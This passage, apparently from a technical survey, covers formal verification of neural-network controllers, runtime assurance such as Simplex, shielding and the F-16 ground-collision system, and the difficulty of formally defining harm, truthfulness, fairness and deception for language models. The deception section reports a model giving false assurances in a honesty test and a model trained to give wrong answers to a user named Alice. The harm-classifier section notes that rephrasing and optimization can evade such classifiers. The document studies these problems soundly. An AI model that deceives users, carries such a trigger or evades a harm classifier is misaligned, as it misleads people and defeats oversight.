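The unsettled cases aren't necessarily unsafe. In CORA's simulations of the docking spacecraft, the motion looked stable, but the computed set of reachable states grew too large to be useful. JuliaReach could prove the docking rule after halving the range of starting speeds. The pole on a cart is hard to verify partly because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run has 500 steps in which errors can build up. CORA verified it only after shrinking each side of the box of starting states to 40 per cent of its length, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the volume.

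Training can make a closed loop easier to verify, as it can for a network alone. The two navigation controllers do the same task, but CORA verified the one trained on sets of states about 180 times faster than the one trained on single points.

Each controller has at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. Verifiers can handle far larger networks in isolation, where they need to bound the output only once. The tools' verdicts were essentially the same as in 2025, although JuliaReach had become much faster.

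### VerticalCAS

The VerticalCAS benchmark is a simplified version of ACAS X with nine small networks, one for each piece of advice the system could have given last. An intruder is 129 to 133 feet below the aircraft and will meet it horizontally in 25 seconds. The aircraft is descending at one of four speeds, and it must stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder at each of the next ten one-second steps.

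The specification covers every acceleration the pilot might choose in response to the advice. The tools simplified this by fixing how the pilot chooses: always the middle of the permitted accelerations, or always the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. CORA and CROWN-Reach got the same results, taking less than half a second for each case:

| Initial descent | Middle acceleration | Acceleration closest to the intruder |
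|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |

JuliaReach tried only the middle acceleration and agreed. immrax reported no result.

Some of the violations would have occurred whatever advice the networks gave. The strongest climb in the model accelerates the aircraft upwards at a third of gravity. If an aircraft is descending at 28.5 ft/s with the intruder 133 feet below and starts this climb immediately, it is only about 97 feet above the intruder two seconds later, which is too close to satisfy the specification. The specification is also stricter than preventing a near collision requires, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds apart horizontally when the ten steps end.

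### Adding a camera

All these controllers receive exact positions and speeds, but a car that has to stop for pedestrians receives images. Nobody has a formula that defines a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Such a formula would have to include people in wheelchairs, people in carnival costumes and a child half hidden behind a van, while excluding statues and posters. A formula that did this correctly would be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the car could use it instead of the network.

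The problem exists even for simple scenes. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels. They note that specifying its inputs directly would mean defining every image that looks like a runway. With 256 shades of grey, there are more than 10³⁰⁸ possible images of that size, and almost all of them look like noise.

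Verifiers therefore avoid defining the contents of an image. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is unrealistic to specify lane markings in pixels but easy to specify how accurately software should estimate the car's distance from the lane's centre. Researchers use this idea in three main ways.

Suppose the car in the lane example estimates its position x with a camera, and the estimate is wrong by e metres. The controller now moves the car by −0.5(x + e), so its next position is 0.5x − 0.5e. If x and e are both between −1 and 1, so is the next position. This proves that a car that starts within 1 metre of the centre never strays further than that, provided that no estimate is wrong by more than 1 metre. But a single estimate that is wrong by 3 metres would move a centred car 1.5 metres to the side.

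Mitra and colleagues call such a condition a perception contract. It can be more detailed than a single number, for example by allowing larger errors in some positions than in others. They describe work on automated landing in which researchers used contracts to find the light levels and sun angles at which landing is safe. The general procedure is to start with a wide range of conditions, build a contract from data and attempt the proof, then narrow the range and try again if the proof fails.

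A network verifier can't prove that the software fulfils the contract, because the contract compares the estimate with the aircraft's true position, which is not part of the network's input. Researchers can only estimate how often the contract holds. One method, conformal prediction, measures errors on a set of known cases and chooses a bound that covers most of them. With 99 measured errors, the next error has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest, if the next case comes from the same source as the others. Mitra and colleagues report that researchers used this method to guarantee 75 per cent safety for a simulated racing car with noisy laser sensors. That guarantee would be far too weak for a public road.

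Researchers can model a network's errors by measuring how often each kind occurs, instead of forbidding large ones. Suppose a network classifies a taxiing aircraft as left of the centre line, on it or right of it. On 1,000 test images taken from the left, it outputs "left" 970 times, "centre" 25 times and "right" 5 times. An aircraft on the left therefore has an estimated 0.5 per cent chance of steering the wrong way. A probabilistic model checker can combine these error rates with a model of the aircraft's motion to calculate the chance that it leaves the taxiway.

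Mitra and colleagues describe a study that did this for aircraft taxiing, using confidence intervals to account for the limited data. In the invented example, five errors in 1,000 are compatible with a true error rate between about 0.2 and 1.2 per cent. The guarantee is therefore a range of probabilities at a stated confidence level, and it holds only if the test images are representative of those in service.

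A shadow that confuses the network in one image will probably still be there in the next, so errors in successive images are unlikely to be independent. Three wrong-way answers in a row are therefore likely to happen more often than the roughly one time in eight million expected if errors were independent. Many of the methods in the survey treat every image separately, and Mitra and colleagues leave modelling the sequence to future work.

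Katz, Corso and colleagues trained a second network on 10,000 flight simulator images to generate images of a runway. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for other variation in the scene. Joining this generator to the steering network reduces the inputs to verify from 128 to four, and the proof then covers every image the generator can make. A VNN-COMP benchmark uses the same method with generated images of a car.

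The proof divides the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. It shows that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere on it with a reasonably small heading error. If the aircraft starts within 10 degrees of the correct heading, it reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there.

These results required a very simple picture of the world. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that the original images were 200 by 360 pixels in colour, so reducing them to 8 by 16 grey pixels left 128 numbers out of 216,000. The training images came from one 200-metre stretch of runway. The researchers also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs because extreme values often produced visibly flawed images. To check the generator, they measured how far each training image was from the nearest image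 it could produce. This check can reveal a bad generator, but it can't show that the generator covers every image the camera will take.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, applied the approach to emergency braking. A car starts up to 60 metres from a stationary obstacle, at up to 30 m/s, and uses images of 32 by 32 pixels to decide how hard to brake 20 times a second. They divided the starting states into 10,000 cells and compared their results with those of the 2024 method:

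| Image generator | Method | Proved safe | Failure found | Unsettled | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, grey images | 2024 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Older, grey images | 2026 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New, colour images | 2026 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Much of the improvement came from working backwards from the collision as well as forwards from the start, which settled 3,774 cells in the second row. Nearly all the unsettled cells in the third row are ones the researchers had not yet analyzed.

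Most of the failures occur because the car starts with too little room to stop, and they have little to do with the camera. Full braking decelerates the car at 7.9 m/s², so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 m/s. From about 32 per cent of the starting states, the car would collide even if it braked fully from the first moment.

The second row leaves no cell unsettled, but this result is weaker than it looks because the older generator draws the scene badly. It scores 0.45 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical to the simulator's images, and Akinwande and colleagues found that it reproduces the average brightness but loses the scene's structure. Their new colour generator scores 0.82, but it also learned from a simulator, and they state that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera it replaces.

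More accurate perception was also harder to verify. The colour results use a small network that misjudges distance by 0.38 metres on average. With ten GPU-hours, the researchers could prove 120 cells safe for this network, but only ten for a larger one with an average error of 0.17 metres. An engineer might therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one with more cells proved safe.

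Whichever method researchers use, the theorem about a camera-guided vehicle has the form "if perception behaves like this, the vehicle is safe". The proof establishes this conditional statement, but not that perception behaves as assumed. Engineers' only evidence for that assumption is measurements from particular roads or runways in particular weather. If the camera misses a pedestrian in a way the contract excludes or the generator never produces, the car can hit that person without contradicting the proof. The car also can't check the assumption directly while driving, because it would need to know the true position of the pedestrian it missed.

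## Checking the assumptions while the system runs

As it drives, a car can check whether it still has room to stop and whether its camera and radar agree, though it can't tell directly that its camera has missed a pedestrian. Runtime assurance uses such checks to limit what an unverified controller can do. A small program overrides the controller when necessary, so engineers have to verify only that program and the action it takes. The controller can be a large neural network, or even a person. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the proof doesn't get harder as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when the controller changes.

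### A verified backup and a verified switch

The best-known design, Simplex, dates from the 1990s and has three parts. An advanced controller does the normal work and needs no proof. A simpler backup controller is proven to keep the system safe. A switch, also verified, selects which controller is in charge. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the design to a driving instructor's car, with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

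The switch must act while the backup can still prevent a violation. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes admissible states, which currently break no safety rule, from recoverable states, from which the backup can prevent any later violation. For example, a car one metre from an obstacle and travelling towards it at 20 m/s is in an admissible state but not a recoverable one.

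Simplex is safe if it starts in a recoverable state and the switch lets the advanced controller continue only when the next state is certain to be recoverable. Otherwise the backup takes over, and by definition it keeps the state recoverable.

For the car approaching a stationary obstacle, the switch can use the rule derived earlier from the invariant. At 20 m/s, it leaves a neural network in control for the next half-second if the obstacle is at least 54.35 metres away. Otherwise it hands control to the backup, which brakes. If the distances and braking rates are right, even a badly trained network can't cause a collision.

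The recoverable states of a more complicated machine are hard to calculate in advance. Many systems instead repeatedly simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state and check that it ends somewhere safe, such as at a standstill. Hobbs and colleagues note that this is usually feasible for complex systems, but that the simulation becomes less reliable as the manoeuvre gets longer.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that such checks can replace an advance proof that the backup is safe. The system stores a sequence of commands that has passed a safety check and replaces it only when a new sequence also passes. In one case study, this provably prevented collisions among simulated F-16s, even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

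### Shielding a learned controller

Shielding applies the same idea to a controller that learns by trial and error. A program called a shield blocks any action the controller chooses that could make a violation unavoidable.

Suppose a warehouse robot moves on this grid:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: floor | 2: floor | 3: floor | 4: charger |
| 5: floor | 6: belt | 7: belt | 8: drop |

At each step, the robot can stay where it is or move one cell up, down, left or right. The conveyor belt carries the robot one cell to the right per step, and the robot can't drive off it. The rule is that the robot never enters cell 8.

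An algorithm builds the shield by working backwards. It starts a list with cell 8, then adds every cell from which all actions lead to a cell already on the list. This adds cell 7, then cell 6, and no others, because the robot can safely stay in any of the remaining cells. The shield then blocks every move into cells 6, 7 and 8, which means moving down from cells 2, 3 and 4 and moving right from cell 5. The robot can still reach the charger along the top row.

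A simpler program that blocked only moves into cell 8 would fail because it would let the robot onto the belt, and once the robot reached cell 7, no safe action would be left.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) presents an algorithm that builds shields from rules in temporal logic. In its experiments, the shielded learners did at least as well as the unshielded ones, and usually better. The main drawback, according to the paper, is that shielding requires at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe.

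Such a model can easily be wrong. Suppose a worn wheel sometimes turns a move to the right into a move down. The shield above allows the robot to move right from cell 2, so the robot could end up on the belt. A shield that accounts for the worn wheel would block that move. The robot would then be safe, but it could never reach the charger.

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch can make a car alternate abruptly between normal driving and full braking. A control barrier function makes the intervention gradual. It is a number h that measures the safety margin, positive when the system is safe and zero at the limit. The controller may let h shrink, but no faster than a chosen multiple of h:

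dh/dt ≥ −α·h

The smaller the margin h, the more slowly it may shrink. If h starts at h₀, it is at least h₀·e^(−αt) after t seconds, so it never falls below zero.

For a car at speed v and distance d from an obstacle, a suitable margin is the distance left over after stopping:

h = d − v² / (2b)

If u is the car's acceleration, the margin changes at the rate −v − v·u/b. Putting this into the condition gives a limit on u:

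u ≤ b·(α·h/v − 1)

If v = 20 m/s, d = 60 metres, b = 5 m/s² and α = 0.5 per second, the car needs 40 metres to stop, so the margin h is 20 metres and may shrink by at most 10 metres per second. The upper limit on u is 5 × (10/20 − 1) = −2.5 m/s², so the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder. If the neural network outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s², which would shrink the margin by 28 metres per second, the safety program replaces it with the nearest permitted command, −2.5 m/s². A tenth of a second later, the car is travelling at 19.75 m/s, the obstacle is 58.01 metres away and the margin is 19.01 metres.

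At the same speed, other distances give these limits:

| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | What the car may do |
|---|---|---|
| 96 m | 56 m | Accelerate at up to 2 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | Hold its speed |
| 60 m | 20 m | Brake at 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 40 m | 0 m | Brake at 5 m/s² |

The limit never requires more braking than the car can produce, because h already accounts for the stopping distance. A larger α makes the car brake later and harder. With α = 2, the car could still accelerate at 60 metres. The proof also assumes that the program adjusts the command continuously, so a computer that adjusts it only at intervals needs a little extra margin.

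### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from more than 17,000 feet. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground, as Hobbs and colleagues describe.

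Auto GCAS works like Simplex, with the pilot as the unverified controller. It uses navigation data, a model of the aircraft's performance and a stored terrain map to predict the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover now. If that path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

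Its developers ranked three requirements in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots can turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots switch it off.

In 1995, researchers studied how late the system should act by having pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The developers concluded that an automatic recovery starting with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not be a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

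Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system, which entered service in late 2014, with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli division gave the same numbers as a minimum in December 2026. But *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) had already given these numbers, so the count may be out of date. It also leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

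The formal work on Auto GCAS seems to have focused on its requirements. Slides from the US Air Force's research laboratory, *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems Verifiable Requirements for Complex Systems*, report that researchers applied formal patterns to 90 per cent of them. This makes requirements precise, but it doesn't prove that the software meets them.

The main public evidence for the software comes from flight tests. The U.S. Air Force reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. Even if those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 560, at 95 per cent confidence. That rate would be very good for a last resort, but the test record is much weaker evidence than a proof covering every dive. Auto GCAS contains no neural network and performs only one manoeuvre on the F-16,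 so it ought to be easier to verify than most controllers.

### A smoother override in flight

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a gradual override called Guardrails on a modified F-16. A pilot flew 14 test scenarios in September 2024 and tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force.

Guardrails repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, usually a level 180-degree turn, and takes h to be the smallest safety margin along the simulated path. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

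command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

Far from any limit, λ is almost zero and the pilot flies normally. At the limit, h is zero, so λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The constant β sets how close to the limit the backup begins to take over. Unlike a standard barrier function, this method doesn't need the derivative of h, which takes a lot of computation for an aircraft.

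The aircraft stayed between its floor of 18,700 feet and its ceiling of 22,700 feet, and within its permitted airspace. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 scenarios as successes, but the g-force briefly exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The overshoots occurred because the real aircraft responds to commands in a more complicated way than the model assumes.

Guardrails also intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor, where the aircraft bobbed up and down as the pilot pushed against the limit. Giving the backup more control would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control. The researchers had earlier tested the method on a small drone, which braked to a stop from over 100 km/h without crossing a virtual wall.

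### Monitoring the assumptions

A switch can rely on its proof only while the proof's assumptions hold, so engineers add monitors for the assumptions themselves.

**Operating conditions.** If a proof assumes that a car can brake at 4 m/s², a monitor can estimate the tyres' grip and make the car slow down on ice. The two-car theorem also assumes a limit on how hard the front car brakes. This is more difficult to check in time, because the following car can measure braking beyond that limit only once it has begun, when the gap may already be too small.

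Auto GCAS has several checks of this kind. It doesn't start a recovery if the aircraft is flying too slowly, or if a subsystem it depends on has failed, since faulty navigation data might lead it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues also describe checks for implausible values and for components that have stopped sending regular signals. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) extends such checks to the contracts between components, so that each component's switch accounts for what that component assumes about the others.

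**Sensor agreement.** Suppose a proof assumes that both the camera and the radar estimate the gap to within 2 metres. If their estimates differ by more than 4 metres, at least one is off by more than 2 metres and the assumption is false. But agreement doesn't show that either is right, because both could miss the same pedestrian or be 10 metres out in the same direction.

**Unfamiliar inputs.** A monitor can compare each camera image with the training images, for example by measuring how far a numerical summary of the image is from theirs. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the car slows down or hands over to a backup that doesn't use the camera. The threshold is hard to choose. With a camera taking 20 images per second, a monitor that wrongly flags one normal image in a thousand would raise a false alarm every 50 seconds on average. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but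 miss more unfamiliar scenes. The network can also misread an image that looks familiar, so this kind of monitor provides statistical evidence at best.

### When the protection fails

Runtime assurance needs a backup that works from wherever the machine happens to be, because even a perfect switch can't help without a safe backup. A car can often stop, but stopping on a railway crossing isn't safe. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its backup might be to fly in a circle, which requires enough room to turn.

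The backup also has to be strong enough to work when it starts late. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) studied how to bring ground-collision avoidance to small civil aircraft, whose autopilots generally command manoeuvres of less than 2 g. A gentler pull-up has to begin earlier, which makes unnecessary interventions more likely. Their test flights suggested that having several escape paths to choose from can partly compensate for this. In 53 flights, the experimental system avoided the terrain in re-creations of real accidents, but the tests exposed critical deficiencies in its software.

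The switch depends on accurate measurements of the machine's state. In the obstacle example, suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and its sensor reports a distance of 60 metres when the true distance is 45. The switch leaves the network in control for another half-second. If the network accelerates, the car ends up 34.75 metres from the obstacle and needs 44.1 metres to stop. Engineers can prevent this by subtracting the largest possible sensor error from every measurement, but only if they know how large that error can be. Auto GCAS also depends on its map, so it can't avoid a hill that the map leaves out.

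The backup and the switch also have to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. If all three programs share a computer and its operating system crashes, the backup stops too. Running them on a verified kernel such as seL4 reduces this risk but doesn't protect against a hardware failure.

Finally, too much caution can make a safe system useless. LeClair and colleagues say that pilots often ignore or disable collision warnings that go off unnecessarily. F-16 pilots can select a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, which interrupts them less but also protects them less. For a driverless car, engineers have to build that choice into the software before they know which roads the car will use.

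## Why harmlessness and honesty have no usable formal definition

A car that keeps its distance satisfies a condition on positions and speeds. People want other things from a general-purpose language model. It should give no dangerous help, state no falsehoods, treat groups of people fairly and deceive nobody. A specification for any of these could begin with the same line:

for every conversation x and every reply y the model can give to x, Acceptable(x, y)

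"Acceptable" is the hard term to define. In the distance rule, "safe distance" stood for a calculation a program can carry out. To define "Acceptable", someone would have to write a calculation that takes two pieces of text and returns "true" exactly when the reply is harmless, or honest, or fair.

Seshia and colleagues warned that specifying a learned component may be impossible "if the task involves a version of the Turing test", in which a machine must converse well enough to pass for a human. Recent reviews report little progress on this. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025) finds that the properties of generative models are harder to identify, define and formalize than those of networks that classify or predict. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025. It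 excludes false statements by language models from its scope and lists language models among the subjects for future research.

### Dangerous help

Suppose someone asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. A correct list protects a parent about to clean the bathroom, but it also helps a person who wants to hurt a neighbour. The question and reply are identical in both cases, so Acceptable(x, y) must give both the same value, although only one ends in harm. A developer can still decide that the model should answer, since most people ask for good reasons, but a proof that the model follows this policy would not show that nobody gets hurt.

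Formal definitions of harm do exist. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. The definition also gives each outcome a utility, which is a number for how good it is for the person concerned, and sets a default utility for comparison. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes the outcome to be worse than the default.

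People can disagree about the default against which harm is measured. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who dies because an automated system overlooked an operable tumour. The family compares this outcome with what a human doctor would probably have achieved. The hospital argues that using the system was the best policy overall, so only outcomes possible under that policy should count. Beckers and colleagues consider it an advantage that their definition makes such disputes explicit. The rival definition in *Counterfactual harm* (2022) measures harm against a default action, so somebody still has to choose that action.

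Suppose a chatbot's reply persuades a reader to sell some shares, and the price then rises. To decide whether the reply harmed the reader, an investigator would need to know whether the reader would have sold anyway and how much the loss matters to them. The investigator would also need a baseline for comparison, which might be the reader's position if the model had said nothing, or if a competent adviser had answered. The investigator could find out most of this afterwards, but a proof would need it in advance, for every reader and every subject.

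In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) likewise say that specifying a chatbot that must never give harmful advice would require a very detailed model of the world, and that "harm" would still have borderline cases. Refusing every request wouldn't avoid the problem. Beckers and colleagues allow that a failure to act can be a cause, so a model that refuses to explain how to help a choking child could harm that child.

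### False statements

For truthfulness, Acceptable(x, y) would mean that every claim in the reply is true. A program would first have to identify those claims. The meaning of "Yes" depends on the question, and a chapter of a novel may contain no claims. The program would then need the relevant facts, which can change over time. For example, "The pharmacy is open" can be true at noon and false at midnight.

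An engineer could have the specification check replies against a table instead of the world. For example, it might require every population figure to match an official list of cities. This works as a specification if replies have a fixed format, such as a city followed by a number, although it would accept figures that repeat the list's errors and reject true figures that the list omits. If replies are free text, the program checking them would also have to handle sentences such as "Lisbon has more than half a million people" and "Lisbon is smaller than Madrid", which it would again have to interpret.

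### Fair treatment

Fairness has several formal definitions, and researchers have proved that particular neural networks satisfy some of them. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives the example of proving that a sensitive feature, such as sex or race, doesn't influence a network's output. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019) aims to certify a similar property for all of a network's inputs, not only for those close to one example.

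Suppose a lender approves a loan if the following score is at least 30, with income and debt in thousands and s equal to 0 for men and 1 for women:

score = income − 0.5 × debt − 2s

A man with an income of 41 and a debt of 20 scores 31 and gets the loan. A woman with the same figures scores 29 and doesn't, so the pair is a counterexample. Without the last term, the score couldn't depend on s, and the proof would be immediate. But if the score also used postcodes, it could still disadvantage one group, because a postcode can reveal a lot about a person's race and income.

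Other definitions compare whole groups, and they can conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would repay a loan. A lender that approved exactly those people would make no errors in either group, but it would approve 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women. To equalize the approval rates, it would have to refuse some people who would repay or approve some who wouldn't. The lender has to choose among the definitions, but a program can check any of them.

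All these definitions need a table of people with one column for the sensitive feature and another for the outcome. *Fairness in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the usual measures assume clear class labels, which language models generally don't produce. If a model writes one reference for Maria and another for Mario, it isn't obvious what should be equal. Requiring the same words would make any random variation a violation. Requiring equal warmth would be more sensible, but there is no formula for warmth.

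Sometimes the texts ought to differ; good medical advice, for example, can depend on whether someone is pregnant. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) also shows that removing sensitive information from training text can remove other useful information. In one example, a sentence explains that Alice had an easy time in South America because she grew up in Portugal. If "Portugal" is removed, the reader can no longer tell that she may have been in Brazil, where people speak Portuguese.

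*Fairness in Large Language Models* describes a substitute, which is to check that word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model) contain no biased associations. A program can check this, but Anthis and colleagues cite evidence that correcting the numbers mostly hides the associations, because the words involved stay close to each other. They also note that fairness guarantees for two models don't carry over to a system that combines them, so engineers can't combine such guarantees the way they combine contracts between the parts of a car.

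Anthis and colleagues' argument is weaker than the word "impossibility" in their title implies. They acknowledge that they didn't develop the argument mathematically and that a new definition might avoid the problems. They also recommend evaluating fairness in particular contexts. For example, if a company uses a language model only to sort job applications into "interview" and "reject", evaluators again have an outcome to compare.

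### Deception

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some result. Leaving out the result, a formula for deceiving a reader about a statement p might be

B_model(¬p) ∧ Goal_model(B_reader(p))

In words, the model believes that p is false and aims to make the reader believe it.

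The rational agents described earlier store their beliefs explicitly, so a verifier can look them up. A language model has no explicit list of beliefs. Anyone with the weights can inspect every number the model computes, but nobody has established which of those numbers, if any, amount to a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes conditions that an internal state would have to meet to count as a belief, and leaves open whether any language model has such states. Lying has no universally accepted definition even for people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*.

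Smith and colleagues show that even single conversations are hard to label. In a scenario from MASK, a set of honesty tests, the instructions cast the model as a secret agent guarding classified documents after a security incident that nobody else knows about. The US president then asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, and added stage directions about its posture and steady voice.

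This reply is dishonest under MASK's rules. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the situation was real. When they asked it who would most likely write such instructions, it often said an AI safety researcher. When they told it to stop role-playing, it almost always returned to its own identity.

In another test, researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. Gemini continued to identify itself as Qwen under ordinary questioning, and the researchers concluded that the instruction had probably changed what the model believed about itself. If so, its false statements about its identity were sincere. The same words can therefore be a lie, fiction or an honest mistake.

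Smith and colleagues also considered a simpler target, statements that the model knows to be false. Identifying these doesn't require knowing the model's intentions, but it still requires knowing its beliefs, and it is unclear whether fiction should count. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning openly plans a deception, the label is usually clear, but a model may also deceive the reader without writing out a plan to do so.

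One part of the problem can be stated formally. Smith and colleagues mention a model that its developers trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice. An engineer could require that the answer to a multiple-choice question stay the same when only the user's name changes. A program would only have to compare the answer letters to check this. The check could reveal that the answers depend on the name, but not whether the model was trying to mislead Alice or had merely learned a reflex.

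### Rules about form

The easiest substitute for a rule about a reply's meaning is a rule about its form, that is, which symbols it contains and in what order. Before each token is sampled, a short program can remove every candidate token that would complete a banned word. A proof about that program covers every possible reply, whatever the network's weights.

A ban on the word "poison" would block first-aid advice for a child who has swallowed poison, but allow poisoning instructions that use a chemical name, a misspelling or another language. Similarly, a grammar can guarantee that a reply is a valid date or a well-formed program, but the date may be wrong and the program may delete the user's files.

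### A network as the definition of harm

Developers can also train a second network, a classifier, on replies that people have labelled harmful or harmless. Its score C(x, y) takes the place of the missing definition, and the specification becomes C(x, y) < 0.5. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a logical specification can include neural networks in this way to cover concepts that are hard to define by hand.

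This specification is easy to satisfy. If a program releases only those replies that score below 0.5, no released reply can violate it. Whether the guarantee is worth anything depends on the classifier's errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model writes a million replies, of which 1,000 are harmful. The classifier misses 5 per cent of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones:

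| | Released | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 50 | 950 |
| Harmless replies | 989,010 | 9,990 |

Although the proof is correct, 50 harmful replies still reach users, and about 91 per cent of the blocked replies are harmless. Users who want a harmful reply can also rephrase their request. If the classifier had an independent 5 per cent chance of missing each version, someone who tried 20 versions would have a 64 per cent chance of success.

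Training the model to get low scores can make the classifier less reliable. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure may track harm well in normal use and stop doing so once a system optimizes for it. The scores would fall whether the model learned to write fewer harmful replies or to write harmful replies that the classifier doesn't recognize.

A harm classifier's error rates are also less certain than a camera's, because engineers can check a camera's estimate against an aircraft's measured position but can check the classifier only against people's judgements. If two groups of labellers disagreed about three replies in every thousand, they would disagree about 3,000 replies in the example, three times the number of harmful ones.

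### Learned and probabilistic specifications

To address the problem they had warned about, Seshia and colleagues proposed that engineers specify the behaviour of the whole system precisely and accept an approximate, "likely" specification for the learned part. Engineers could infer this specification from examples of behaviour, a technique called specification mining, and use numerical scores as well as yes-or-no conditions.

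Examples often fit more than one rule. If labellers prefer a short, polite reply to a long, rude one, they may care about politeness, brevity or both. A short, rude reply would help to separate these explanations, but only if someone thinks of including it. Dalrymple and colleagues report that the same problem affects reward functions, which express preferences as numbers. Even unlimited amounts of most kinds of data don't determine a single reward function. The function inferred from the data can also depend heavily on assumptions about how people's choices reflect their preferences.

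A learned reward function is also usually unreadable. Lawyers can read a traffic rule and notice that it leaves out convoys, but they can't find such an omission by reading a million weights. A reward function used as a specification therefore needs as much testing as the model it is supposed to check.

A probabilistic specification might require Pr(Acceptable(x, y)) ≥ 0.999. This allows for occasional unacceptable replies, but "Acceptable" still needs a definition. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several candidate definitions and giving each a probability. If one definition had a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, a reply that satisfied only the first would be acceptable with a probability of 0.8. That figure is only as reliable as the probabilities given to the definitions, and both definitions could be wrong.

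Dalrymple and colleagues defend their programme by arguing that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should do. They also expect AI to make specifications easier to write, for instance by finding cases where two candidate definitions disagree. This should help whenever people can agree on a case once they see it. It wouldn't help much with the question about cleaning products, where the harmful and harmless cases look identical.

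### Undefined properties in cars and language models

Cars and language models both have properties that engineers can define and properties that nobody can:

| | Has a definition | Has no usable definition |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Keeps the minimum gap; stops at a red light | Recognizes every pedestrian; drives considerately |
| Language model | Writes a valid date; never uses a given word | Gives no dangerous help; deceives nobody |

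A network's size does not determine whether it has a clear specification. A huge language model that could only output one of the five ACAS Xu advisories would have one, even if no tool could verify that the model met it, while a tiny network that wrote messages of condolence would lack one.

Seshia and colleagues advise specifying the behavior of the whole system. This works for a car because a collision can be defined by the positions of objects, so the specification doesn't have to define a pedestrian in pixels. Specifying the whole system doesn't solve the problem of defining harmlessness or honesty for a chatbot, because the result that matters is what readers understand, believe and do, which would also need a formal definition.

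### A form-filling assistant

A narrower job can give a language model a result that a program can check. Suppose a bank uses one only to help customers change their address. The bank could require that:

- the assistant only asks questions from a fixed list or fills in the form;
- the new postcode appears in the postal directory;
- every entry in the form appears word for word in the customer's messages;
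- G(open record → O authenticated), where O means "at some time up to now";
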